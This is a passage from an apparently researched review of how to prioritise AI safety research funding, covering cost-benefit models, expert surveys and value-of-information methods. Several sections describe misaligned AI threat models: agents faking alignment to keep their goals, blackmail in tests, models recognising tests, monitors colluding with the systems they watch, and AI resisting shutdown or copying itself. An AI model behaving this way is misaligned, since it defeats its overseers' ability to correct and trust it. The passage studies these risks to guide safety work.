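| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best budget is smaller than in the baseline if spending is less effective, but also if it is more effective, because the work then takes less time. The best budget is therefore a poor guide to how much good the research does.

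Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the starting risk from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share from 0 to 100 percent, and the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate from 0 to 99 percent. He also varied the value of life and the length of the period. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. When the starting risk could be as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent. In an article for Stanford's business school (Gilson 2026), Jones said he couldn't give the exact number but that it was far above current spending.

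Each run assumes perfect knowledge of the risk and of how well the spending works, so the 8.1 percent average is not quite a recommendation to a government.

### Ten years of spending at the price of one

A more serious problem is that the published percentages seem to undercount the cost. In the baseline, each person gives up 15.8 percent of income for ten years, or about $134,000. In return, the risk of extinction falls by a third of a percentage point. Someone who valued their life at $10 million would value that reduction at about $33,000, and so would refuse the trade.

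The discrepancy arises because the equations use ten years of spending to calculate how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption to calculate the cost. With all ten years of lost consumption counted, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys 42 cents' worth of safety instead of $4.23, and the best amount to spend is zero. The same correction would make zero the best amount in most of the simulated futures.

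Large budgets can still be justified if the risk is higher or if people also value future generations. In the baseline, counting the full cost has the same effect as dividing the starting risk by ten, so a 5 percent risk would justify spending 8.3 percent of GDP, the figure Jones reports for a 0.5 percent risk. A 5 percent risk is not an extreme assumption, since Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Keeping the risk at 1 percent but valuing one future generation, as in the last row of the table, would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP.

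Jones's model addresses the objection in its structure, because it makes the risk depend on spending and allows the best budget to be zero. But it offers no evidence against the objection, because Jones chose plausible values for the effectiveness numbers rather than deriving them from the record of safety research. Gan set the productivity of safety research in the compute-allocation model in much the same way. Jones's model also counts everything that might lower the risk as one kind of spending, so it can't distinguish a research programme from a slowdown in AI development.

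### What would another researcher achieve?

In an earlier study, *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate the effect of added spending from the size of the research field. They compared AI safety with preparing foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms and sugar made from plant fibre, which could feed people if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun. They measured both causes by the share of humanity's long-term potential that each dollar preserves.

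The AI half of the model, which builds on work by the Oxford Prioritisation Project and two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has these main inputs:

| Input | Average | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers by the time dangerous AI arrives | 500 | 90 to 1,000 |
| Share of bad scenarios averted by doubling all safety work | 3% | 0.1% to 10% |
| Researchers eventually gained by adding one now | 2.3 | 0.75 to 5 |
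| Cost of one researcher's career | $6 million | $3 million to $10 million |

Doubling the field would add 500 researchers and avert 3 percent of the bad scenarios, an average of 0.006 percent per new researcher. Because returns diminish, the first new researcher achieves about 1.4 times the average, and drawing in others multiplies the effect by 2.3. Under the model's inputs, the risk from AI is about 5.5 percent of humanity's potential. Multiplying these averages together implies that one $6 million career preserves about a thousandth of 1 percent of that potential. At the same rate, $1 billion would preserve about 0.18 percent.

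In that estimate, the value of a dollar varies by a factor of 500 between the 5th and 95th percentiles. For $1 billion, the range is 0.002 to 1 percent of humanity's potential. The input for the effect of doubling all safety work already varies by a factor of 100, and it is a judgement rather than a measurement.

Denkenberger and colleagues ran the comparison with two sets of inputs for resilient foods, one based partly on a survey and the other on Sandberg's estimates. On average, the 100-millionth dollar spent on resilient foods did 6 times as much good as a dollar for AI safety with the survey inputs, and 4 times as much with Sandberg's. Confidence that food was the better use of that dollar was 84 percent with the survey inputs and 93 percent with Sandberg's. Resilient foods had received less than $1 million at the time, and the next dollar spent on them did 400 times as much good as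 a dollar for AI safety with the survey inputs, and 100 times as much with Sandberg's.

Several features of the study favour food. Only 8 of the 32 researchers surveyed replied, and four of them were affiliated with ALLFED, which ran the survey and works on resilient foods. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and say that doubts about the model itself should greatly reduce confidence in the result. They found that three to five of the most important food inputs would have to be pessimistic at once to reverse the ranking, but they did not run the same test on the AI inputs. If doubling safety work averted 10 percent of the bad scenarios instead of 3, which is still within the model's range, the advantage of the 100-millionth dollar spent on food would shrink from 6 and 4 times to about 1.8 and 1.2.

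The AI estimate also makes safety research look cheap by Jones's standard. Denkenberger and colleagues calculate that the research saves a life in the present generation at an average cost of $16 to $12,000, while American regulators would pay about $10 million to save one.

In Jones's baseline, the first $1 billion lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.00001 percentage points, roughly 16,000 times less than the 0.18 percent above. Denkenberger and colleagues assume a higher starting risk, which accounts for a factor of five or six. Most of the rest comes from the scale of spending each model uses to set its returns. Jones assumes how much spending an entire year's GDP would reduce the risk and works back from there, so his first billion reduces it hardly more than his hundredth. Denkenberger and colleagues start from a field of a few hundred people, where one more researcher makes a noticeable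 difference. The smaller scale is the relevant one for a funder with millions or even billions to spend, but the estimate there rests on a guess about how much doubling the field would reduce the risk.

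## Which technical problems matter most across scenarios?

A funder of safety research has to choose among problems, such as detecting deception in AI systems or supervising them on tasks too hard for people to check. The value of solving one problem depends on the solutions to the others, as with the gates in Barrett and Baum's fault tree. A funder who estimates each value separately and picks the highest can therefore be badly misled.

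### Complements and substitutes

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there are three problems, P, Q and R. Researchers will solve P in time with probability 0.9, and Q and R with probability 0.5 each, independently of one another. How much a guaranteed solution adds depends on which combinations are enough for safety:

| | All three are necessary | Any one is enough | P is necessary, with either Q or R |
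|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with no guarantees | 0.225 | 0.975 | 0.675 |
| Gain from guaranteeing P | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| Gain from guaranteeing Q | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| Gain from guaranteeing Q and R | 0.675 | 0.025 | 0.225 |

If all three are necessary, guaranteeing P adds almost nothing, because researchers will probably solve it anyway and Q or R will usually remain unsolved. Guaranteeing Q adds nine times as much. Guaranteeing both Q and R adds 0.675, which is 50% more than the sum of their separate values, so they are what economists call complements.

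If any one solution is enough, the problems are substitutes. The chance of success is already 0.975, so further solutions can add at most 0.025, even in combination. In the last column, Q and R are substitutes but both complement P, so a funder who has paid for Q gains nothing from R.

The ranking can also reverse when a grant buys partial progress. Suppose a grant raises the chance of solving one problem by ten percentage points. If all three are necessary, the grant adds 0.045 when spent on Q and 0.025 when spent on P. If any one is enough, it adds 0.005 for Q and 0.025 for P. P is the better choice in that case because finishing the most promising method is the surest way to have one that works.

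Having several substitutes is reassuring only if they fail for different reasons. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together only once in ten billion times. But the techniques share weak points, such as the people who write the safety code and the hardware that runs it. Suppose a shared flaw has a 10 percent chance of defeating P, Q and R at once. When any one of them is enough, the chance of success falls from 0.975 to about 0.88. Removing the flaw would add about 0.10 to that chance, while perfecting any one method would add only about 0.02.

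Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) describes three grounds for believing that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe. The system may lack the ability, it may be sufficiently aligned, or its developer may have put safeguards around it that it couldn't defeat even if it tried, an approach known as AI control. Any one of these would be enough, so control and alignment are substitutes as long as the safeguards hold. The parts of a control setup can also share flaws. In one version, a second AI system monitors the first, and Anthropic warns that the monitor may fail in exactly the cases where the first system misbehaves, for instance because the two are colluding.

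### From a research agenda to a safer outcome

To tell which solutions are complements, a funder needs to know how each one is meant to reduce risk. The MTAIR project tried to add this information to its map of the AI risk debate. On that map, people can avoid misaligned AI of roughly human ability by never building AI that capable, aligning it before it arrives, or correcting it as they go.

The module on research agendas covers what its modellers call "two and a half" approaches. The most detailed is iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), which uses teams of aligned AI systems to help train a more capable one, and then repeats the process. On the map, IDA succeeds only if all of the following hold:

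- The research finishes before the dangerous AI arrives.
- The training rewards behaviour that the overseers actually want.
- Systems trained this way are affordable to train, competitive to run, and able to reach any level of capability.

If iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) succeeded, it would keep AI systems open to correction, which makes it easier to fix mistakes along the way. But IDA mainly addresses what the training rewards, and a model may perform well in training while learning some other goal. The modellers could not work out how a solution to one part of alignment should combine with solutions to the rest, which a funder would need to know to tell complements from substitutes.

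The next agenda is foundational research, represented by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work on designing highly reliable agents. It would help by aligning AI in advance. The modellers used a simplified placeholder for this agenda because they found that people on different sides of the debate about it disagreed on what the debate was about.

The remaining half is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The map gives each agenda its own path to safety, which fits interpretability poorly because other methods on the map use it to detect deception or discourage it during training. Critics question whether interpretability tools will work on much larger models, whether models could learn to fool them, and whether the tools might make some flaws harder to see.

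This was among the least finished parts of the map. The modellers said it loosely covered a few aspects of the agendas, and they were unsure how long each agenda would take or what partial success would be worth. They asked researchers for this information and gave a made-up answer as a template. In it, an agenda has a 5 percent chance of producing a workable method within five years and a 10 percent chance within twenty, rising to 20 and 30 percent respectively with more money. A funder could use real estimates like these to see how much the extra money adds to the chance of success.

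### Which methods are enough?

A method that is sufficient in one future may be nearly useless in another. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, which develops an idea of the Anthropic researcher Chris Olah, ranks futures by the least sophisticated method that would align transformative AI:

| Level | What would be enough | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, provided nobody gives the AI bad goals | Misuse and recklessness |
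| 2 | Careful training on people's ratings of its behaviour | The AI learns a crude version of what people want |
| 3 | The same, with AI systems supplying extra ratings | As at level 2 |
| 4 | Scalable oversight, which helps people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided | The AI learns to deceive human overseers |
| 5 | Scalable oversight that AI researchers help to improve | As at level 4 |
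| 6 | Oversight that also looks inside the AI | The AI deceives even an overseer who judges its behaviour perfectly |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems | As at level 6, but the AI also learns to evade tools that look inside it |
| 8 | A theory that predicts misalignment before anyone builds the system | A sudden jump in ability defeats earlier methods |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning, the technique behind today's AI | Nobody can align deep-learning systems |
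| 10 | Nothing | Alignment is impossible |

At the easy end of the alignment difficulty scale, the priorities are misuse, economic disruption and international conflict. The danger of someone misusing an aligned AI doesn't depend on how hard it was to align, so misuse makes up a larger share of the total risk when alignment is easy. In the middle, the best investments are scalable oversight, interpretability and policies that give careful developers time to use them. At the hard end, research may not produce a solution in time. Interpretability would still be useful, but mainly for producing evidence that alignment is very hard, which could persuade people to stop building more powerful systems.

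The scale doesn't assign probabilities to its levels, but a funder can. Suppose the difficulty has a 30 percent chance of being between 1 and 3, a 10 percent chance of being at each level from 4 to 7, and a 30 percent chance of being 8 or higher. If current methods reach level 3, they are enough in 30 percent of futures. A method that reached level 4 would raise that to 40 percent, and one that reached level 6 would raise it to 60 percent. But later methods build on earlier ones, so a funder can't skip straight to level 6.

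Methods that are too weak for the problem may also do harm, by creating false confidence and by making a system more commercially useful. In the example above, 60 percent of futures are too hard for a level-4 method. Suppose the method raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.6 in level-4 futures and makes no difference in easier ones. It would then do more harm than good if it lowered that chance by more than 0.1 in the harder futures. Someone who expects alignment to be very hard may therefore see a colleague's safety research as merely helping to build better AI.

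One author ordered the levels by judgement and warns that interpretability might prove easier than scalable oversight. The steps are also uneven, with apparently large jumps after levels 5 and 7. The scale is therefore more useful for showing which futures a method is meant for than for calculating the value of moving up a level.

### Three sources of misalignment

In early 2024, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, estimated how likely each of three sources of misalignment was to be catastrophic. He reviewed the evidence about two years later in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*.

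| Source of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | What Hubinger concluded later |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces a misaligned model by itself | 5–10% | Now 1–5%, because larger models have remained predictors without goals of their own |
| Further training brings out a misaligned persona | 10–15% | This has happened, but so far in cases that people can easily detect |
| Training on long real-world tasks produces agents that seek power | 20–25% | Developers have done little of this training, and it remains his greatest concern |

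He argues that companies have strong reasons to train AI on long tasks, such as running a business, where it helps to acquire resources and influence, and that enough of this training may produce an agent that pursues its own goals consistently over long periods. Such an agent would have a reason to pretend to be aligned, so that its developers don't change those goals before deployment. Its behaviour would then score well, so further training would do nothing to correct its underlying goals.

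Misaligned personas could also become more dangerous as models improve. Hubinger thinks today's worst behaviour, such as blackmail in tests, resembles that of AI villains in fiction. A more capable model could instead imitate how it expects a real misaligned superintelligence to behave, which would probably include hiding its intentions much better.

Hubinger doesn't combine his estimates, but a rough calculation shows what they would imply for priorities. If the three sources are independent and each has the probability in the middle of its range, using the newer range for text prediction, the chance that at least one is catastrophic is about 34 percent. Removing the danger from long tasks would lower this by 19 percentage points, compared with 9 for misaligned personas and only 2 for misalignment from text prediction. Because any one source could be enough for a catastrophe, solutions to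 them are complements, and removing all three would lower the risk by slightly more than the sum of the separate reductions.

These figures aren't enough to decide which research to fund, because Hubinger doesn't estimate how much any method would reduce each danger. It is also unclear whether his probabilities already account for the research people expect to do. The figures exclude the problem of supervising systems smarter than their overseers. Hubinger treats that problem separately, and he had not yet seen it in practice because people could still check a model's work by reading it.

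More recent evidence suggests that oversight is getting harder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI behaviour that undermines control, such as recognising when someone is testing the model, has become a major practical challenge for safety testing. Developers also increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, so people may struggle to verify the oversight.

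Hubinger lists nine research needs. Interpretability comes first because a more capable model may get better at acting aligned in tests without getting better at hiding its thoughts. He also wants more "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. These could show how training on long tasks goes wrong before the same failure occurs in a real product. He includes control as a second line of defence, meant to let people get useful alignment research from a model that may not be trustworthy.

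### What experts would fund

Hubinger's estimates and the ten-level scale each rest mainly on one person's judgement. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, collected the views of 53 experts on 105 areas of technical research. Respondents chose the fields they knew and rated their agreement with two statements about each area, on a scale from 1 to 5:

- Importance: solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of damage.
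- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

Multiplying the two average ratings gives each area's "promise" score, which can be at most 25. Of the 105 areas, 76 had enough ratings to rank. The table shows the top five, the bottom three, and one area that experts considered important but hard:

| Place | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
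|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing whether AI can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, awareness of its situation and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing the ability to carry out cyber attacks | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
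| 44 | Controlling access to AI systems | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |
| 74 | Why very large models can learn well (double descent) | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 75 | Hidden preferences of training algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
| 76 | Mathematics of how training finds a solution | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

The ranking depends heavily on the limit of two years and $10 million. Controlling access has the same importance as testing for deception, but it ranks 44th rather than 3rd because it is less tractable. The limit also lowers the ranking of work on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and on stopping models from copying themselves to other computers. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definition disadvantages slow or expensive research, and they recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for AI-specific security. The top-ranked problems may therefore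 not be the best use of $100 million.

The exact ranks mean little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and it would have fallen to sixth if one of them had chosen 3 instead of 5. About a tenth of the 515 people invited took part, and the organisers encouraged them to rate areas in which they had expertise, so some may have favoured their own work. The 29 unranked areas, which include tests of whether AI can automate AI research and methods for preventing concentration of power, are missing only because too few people rated them.

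The importance question comes close to measuring the value of solving a problem, but respondents don't give a number. Someone who strongly agrees that a solution would significantly reduce the risk might mean a reduction of 5 percent or 80 percent. The threshold of 100 deaths also covers disasters far smaller than the loss of control in most of the models above. Because respondents rated each area separately, the survey can't show whether two areas are complements or substitutes.

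O'Brien and colleagues classify nine of the top 15 areas as evaluation, detection or monitoring. Work in these areas mostly provides information, and a test that reveals a dangerous ability prevents harm only if the developer then adds safeguards or delays release. Testing therefore complements methods that fix or contain the problems it finds, and a funder who backed only the top five areas would rely on others to supply those methods.

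### Newer rankings of security and risk

The choice of formula matters just as much in Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, who rank work on protecting AI systems and defending against attacks that use AI. Fourteen experts rated the importance of each project at a workshop, and seven others rated the effort it would take. Researchers then counted existing projects with the same aim:

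Cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing projects + 1))

The "+ 1" stands for the new project, and the formula rests on the assumption that every project with the same aim contributes equally. If there are three existing projects, a fourth gets credit for a quarter of the value. The formula therefore treats projects with the same aim as substitutes, and would undervalue one that made the others work better.

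Ranking by importance gives a very different list from ranking by cost-effectiveness. The most important project is a national strategy for deterring other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI, while the most cost-effective is an online library of security resources. Only sharing information about incidents and managing the risks of AI agents appear in both top tens.

Before averaging, Gekker and colleagues convert importance ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. A project that everyone rates 4 scores 10, but if three out of ten people rate it 5, the score rises to 37. This scale may reflect a belief that the best projects are far better than good ones, but it also gives a few enthusiasts a lot of influence. Some of the study's designers work for Irregular, which sells security testing, and standards for such testing ranked second in cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses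 this conflict, and the workshop experts, not the company, supplied the importance ratings.

Other 2026 studies answer different questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about how severe the risks are, but did not ask how feasible or effective solutions would be. Casper and colleagues worked with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries to agree on priorities, but did not score them. They gave new emphasis to helping society withstand AI failures and misuse, and to the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

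### Where the lists agree and conflict

The table below compares groups of problems across the scenarios. The three scenario columns show opinion, based on the ten-level scale. The survey did not cover scenarios, so its column gives each area's overall rank out of 76. The last column comes from MTAIR's map, a model without probabilities.

| Problem | Easy, levels 1–3 (opinion) | Middle, levels 4–7 (opinion) | Hard, levels 8–10 (opinion) | Rank (survey) | Role on the map (model) |
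|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A main concern | A smaller share of the risk | A smaller share still | Weapons tests 2nd, cyber tests 5th | Not in the agendas module |
| Training on human or AI feedback | Enough | Not enough, may hide deception | Not enough, may hide deception | AI feedback 69th | None |
| Scalable oversight | Unnecessary | Enough at levels 4 and 5 | Not enough | Debate 32nd, IDA 47th | Keeps AI open to correction |
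| Interpretability | Unnecessary | Enough at level 6, with oversight | Useful as evidence | Applied methods 13th, analysis of circuits 60th | Helps detect deception |
| Experiments on misaligned models | Unnecessary | Needed at level 7 | Unsafe or uninformative | Model organisms 22nd | None |
| Theory of agents | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Needed at level 8 | Decision theory 53rd, embedded agency 59th | Aligns AI in advance |
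| Control of untrusted models | Not on the scale | Not on the scale | Not on the scale | 15th | None |

(Debate is a form of scalable oversight in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a judge. Embedded agency studies agents that are part of the world they reason about.)

Detecting dangerous abilities and hidden misalignment has the broadest support. It dominates the survey, Anthropic puts measurement first in its recommendations, and Casper and colleagues call for tests that work even when a model detects that it is being tested. Detection is useful in every scenario because it can reveal which one has arrived.

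Scalable oversight also appears on nearly every list, but its support is not fully independent. Hubinger works at Anthropic, which published one of the sets of recommendations, and the ten-level scale grew out of a colleague's idea. Anthropic also calls its recommendations a "tasting menu" and neither ranks them nor bases them on a model. The survey respondents, about half of whom were academics, gave the main oversight methods only middling ratings.

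The sources agree about interpretability more than its two survey ranks suggest. Experts rated applying and testing interpretability tools much higher than analysing circuits, the small networks inside a model that carry out particular tasks. They also disagreed strongly about the value of circuit analysis. Hubinger likewise wants to use interpretability mainly to monitor training and check whether fixes work. A funder could support those uses without resolving the disagreement about basic research.

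The sharpest conflict is over theory, which may be the only useful technical work at level 8 of the scale but ranks low in the survey. Both views could be right, because someone who thinks alignment is moderately hard has little reason to fund theory that is needed only if alignment is extremely hard. The low tractability ratings may also reflect the two-year limit. The survey had no question about how hard respondents expected alignment to be, so we can't tell from it how much of the disagreement comes from different beliefs about the future and how much from different views of the research.

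Some harms persist because developers don't adopt the safeguards that research produces. Casper and colleagues report that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but that developers lack strong enough incentives to use them. For example, they consider the science of protecting children from AI-generated abuse images fairly mature, and see the lack of common standards and adoption as the main obstacles. If only half of developers would use a new safeguard, solving the technical problem prevents at most the harm that comes from that half.

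## Which uncertainties are most worth resolving first?

Much of the research that experts rank highest, such as testing models for deception, produces information, and information is valuable only if it changes what somebody does. A funder ranking open questions therefore has to work out which choices depend on each question, how likely the answer is to change those choices, and how much better the new choices would be. Existing work on AI safety covers only parts of this calculation.

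### Finding a cheaper way to reduce a risk

It is hard to put a dollar value on an answer when the benefit is a lower chance of catastrophe. Published estimates of what it is worth to prevent a global catastrophe run from $10 billion to infinity. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, avoids the problem by looking at how much risk reduction each dollar buys. (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk.) He assumes that a funder picks whichever option reduces risk most per dollar. He then calculates how much the funder could pay for research before the research and the chosen option together became no better value than acting without the research:

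Value of research = E[cost before × (risk reduction after / risk reduction before) − cost after]

"Before" is the option the funder would choose without the research, "after" is the option chosen with it, and E is the average over everything uncertain. In Baum's example, research reveals a $20 million project that reduces a risk by 1 percent, as much as the $25 million project the funder would otherwise have chosen, so the research is worth $5 million. If the cheaper project reduced the risk by only 0.9 percent, the formula would give 25 × 0.9 − 20, or $2.5 million.

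Barrett's own example compares two ways to prevent a global catastrophe. One is to track asteroids and deflect any that are heading for Earth. The other is to store a year's food for everyone, which might also help people survive a nuclear war or an impact by a dark comet that telescopes had missed. He ran the comparison with and without nuclear war:

| | Cost | With nuclear war | Without nuclear war |
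|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that asteroid tracking is the better value | $7.5 billion | 20% | 99.9% |
| Chance that the food reserve is the better value | $1.8 trillion | 80% | 0.1% |
| Value of perfect information | – | $2 billion | $400 million |

If these values come entirely from runs in which the answer changes the choice, the smaller one, $400 million without nuclear war, is fragile because it would rest on about ten of Barrett's 10,000 runs, each gaining about $400 billion. With nuclear war included, a fifth of the runs would gain about $10 billion each.

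Barrett claims that research can have positive value when the best option is expected to stay the same. This conflicts with the usual definition of that value. A funder who learns that a planned project is cheaper than expected would have paid the lower price anyway, and bad surprises should balance the good ones on average.

Barrett's method assumes that the funder can afford whichever option turns out best. Someone with $10 billion can't buy a $1.8 trillion food reserve, so learning that the reserve is better value wouldn't change what they fund. He acknowledges that real budgets are limited and that no single body is responsible for all these risks. NASA, for example, can act on evidence about asteroids but doesn't manage food reserves.

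Barrett doesn't work through an AI case. That would require estimates of what each research programme would cost and how much it would reduce the risk, which the expert surveys don't provide. He recommends starting with a broad, rough model of all the risks and options, then using the value of information to decide where to add detail. An AI safety funder could start the same way, with a list of programmes and wide ranges for their costs and effects.

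### Which answers would change a forecast?

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for events that would change people's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events over a year or two) for about an hour each. The interviewer asked each person to estimate the extinction risk, then to name an event that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening by about 2030 and would raise that estimate a lot. The next questions assumed that this event had happened and moved on to about 2050 and then 2070. The result is a conditional tree, a simple Bayesian network in which each branch leads to a new estimate of the risk.

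The researchers turned these ideas into 75 precise questions. For instance, one expert worried about AI systems locking people out of important parts of life. The resulting question lists specific thresholds, such as AI systems preventing at least 5 percent of a country's adult citizens from voting in a national election.

Eight superforecasters and eleven experts estimated how likely various events were and how likely extinction would be if each one happened. The superforecasters first spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers used the results to help choose a shortlist. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, and the experts each answered either three or six of them. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25 percent on average, and the experts put it at 17 percent.

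A question's score is the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would be expected to remove:

Score = 1 − (expected uncertainty after the answer / uncertainty now)

The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a probability p is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

A question's score is the percentage by which someone expects its answer to reduce their uncertainty about a risk. Entropy measures that uncertainty. It is zero when the probability of the risk, p, is 0 or 1 and highest when p is one half. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10 percent and thinks a warning event has a 20 percent chance of happening. If it happened, their estimate would rise to 30 percent, and if it didn't, their estimate would fall to 5 percent. The question of whether the event will happen would then score about 14 percent. A shocking but very unlikely event gets a low score, because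 the person doesn't expect to learn much from waiting for it.

These questions got some of the highest scores from one group or the other:

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response does little to prevent a repeat | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of banking, voting, travel, the internet, housing or work | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
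| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be cheap to make | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Spending on AI is high, alignment looks very hard, and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

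The superforecasters' highest-scoring questions were about visible harm, while the experts' were about alignment. But the scores are too noisy to support an exact ranking. Four to six experts answered each question, and McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two questions. Most of the 3.6 percent in the second row comes from one superforecaster, who gave the event only a 0.5 percent chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. For the 2030 questions, the superforecasters' quick scores had almost no correlation with the ones they gave two months later, although the wording of some questions had changed in between.

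To test whether the interviews produced better questions, the researchers also had the superforecasters rate, in the same way, the AI questions with the most users on two forecasting sites. Among questions about events by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times higher on average. The comparison somewhat favours the interviews, because the researchers had chosen most of their shortlist for high scores, while the sites mostly pick questions that are interesting in themselves. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has since opened ten questions on AI risk to public forecasts, which could show whether the scores stay similar with more people.

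### A large update can leave the choice unchanged

The score that McCaslin and colleagues call "value of information" measures how far an answer should move a forecast, but it doesn't include a decision. A question can therefore score highly and still be useless to a funder, as in the made-up example below. The risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, each question is equally likely to come out yes or no, and the funder must choose between programmes C and D.

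| | Will AI progress be fast? | Will today's training methods work on more capable systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if yes | 30% | 19% |
| Risk if no | 10% | 21% |
| Risk removed by C | 3 points if yes, 2 if no | 4 points if yes, 1 if no |
| Risk removed by D | 2.4 points if yes, 1.6 if no | 1 point if yes, 3 if no |
| Score | 6.5% | 0.06% |
| Value to the funder | 0 | 1 point |

The question about the speed of progress scores about 100 times higher than the one about training methods. But C is the better programme whether progress is fast or slow, so the funder should pay nothing for the answer. The answer about training methods would barely change the forecast, but it determines which programme to fund. A funder who knew it would remove 3.5 points of risk on average, instead of the 2.5 that C removes.

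The score is a better guide when a decision depends directly on the level of risk. For example, a government that would restrict AI development only if the risk were above 5 percent should look for questions whose answers could move its estimate across that threshold.

A high score isn't a reason to prevent the event, either, because the arrows in a conditional tree don't have to represent causes. For example, if developers shut down a power-seeking AI system, many people would think extinction more likely, but leaving the system running wouldn't have made anyone safer.

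### Would the answer persuade anyone?

McCaslin and colleagues have a second measure, the value of discrimination, for how far an answer would bring two people's forecasts together:

Value of discrimination = disagreement now − expected disagreement after the answer

The calculation measures disagreement by how much accuracy each person would gain by adopting the other's forecast, if the other were right. The two may also disagree about how likely each answer to the question is, so the calculation uses a compromise between their probabilities. The result is negative if they expect the answer to increase their disagreement.

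The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* used this kind of measure to look for questions that might settle the argument about AI risk. Over eight weeks in 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics read, debated and made forecasts. One of the best questions they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration. The worried group would be reassured if years of further progress produced no such finding.

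Even so, answering one of the top questions would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the typical pair. The debate itself did little to narrow the gap. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Many participants said that the other side's arguments weren't why their estimates changed. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

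Much of the disagreement is about events too far off to test before 2030. Both the worried group and the sceptics thought AI had about a 90 percent chance of outperforming people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. The worried group's best questions were mostly about alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. Which study is most useful therefore depends on whose decision the funder hopes to change. Research on alignment might help a worried funder choose between programmes but do nothing to persuade a sceptical government to regulate AI.

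### Measuring how hard alignment is

Most alignment research looks for ways to align AI systems, but some people argue that finding out how hard alignment is would be more useful, at least in the short term. One way to define the difficulty is to take the number of years it would take to build AGI if everyone waited until they were 95 percent sure it was safe, and divide it by the number of years it will take at the current pace. A ratio of 1 would mean that safety adds no time, and a ratio of 2 would mean that it doubles the time.

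The argument has three steps. First, informed people disagree widely about this ratio and have little direct evidence to settle it. Second, showing that alignment is hard may be easier than solving it. For instance, if AI systems tend to deceive their overseers or behave differently in new situations, researchers may be able to produce those failures in small, harmless models. Third, the answer would change policy. Developers could continue with some confidence if alignment were easy, but if it were out of reach for 50 years, the only safe course would be a long halt to AGI development. Few governments would consider such a halt while the need for it is in doubt.

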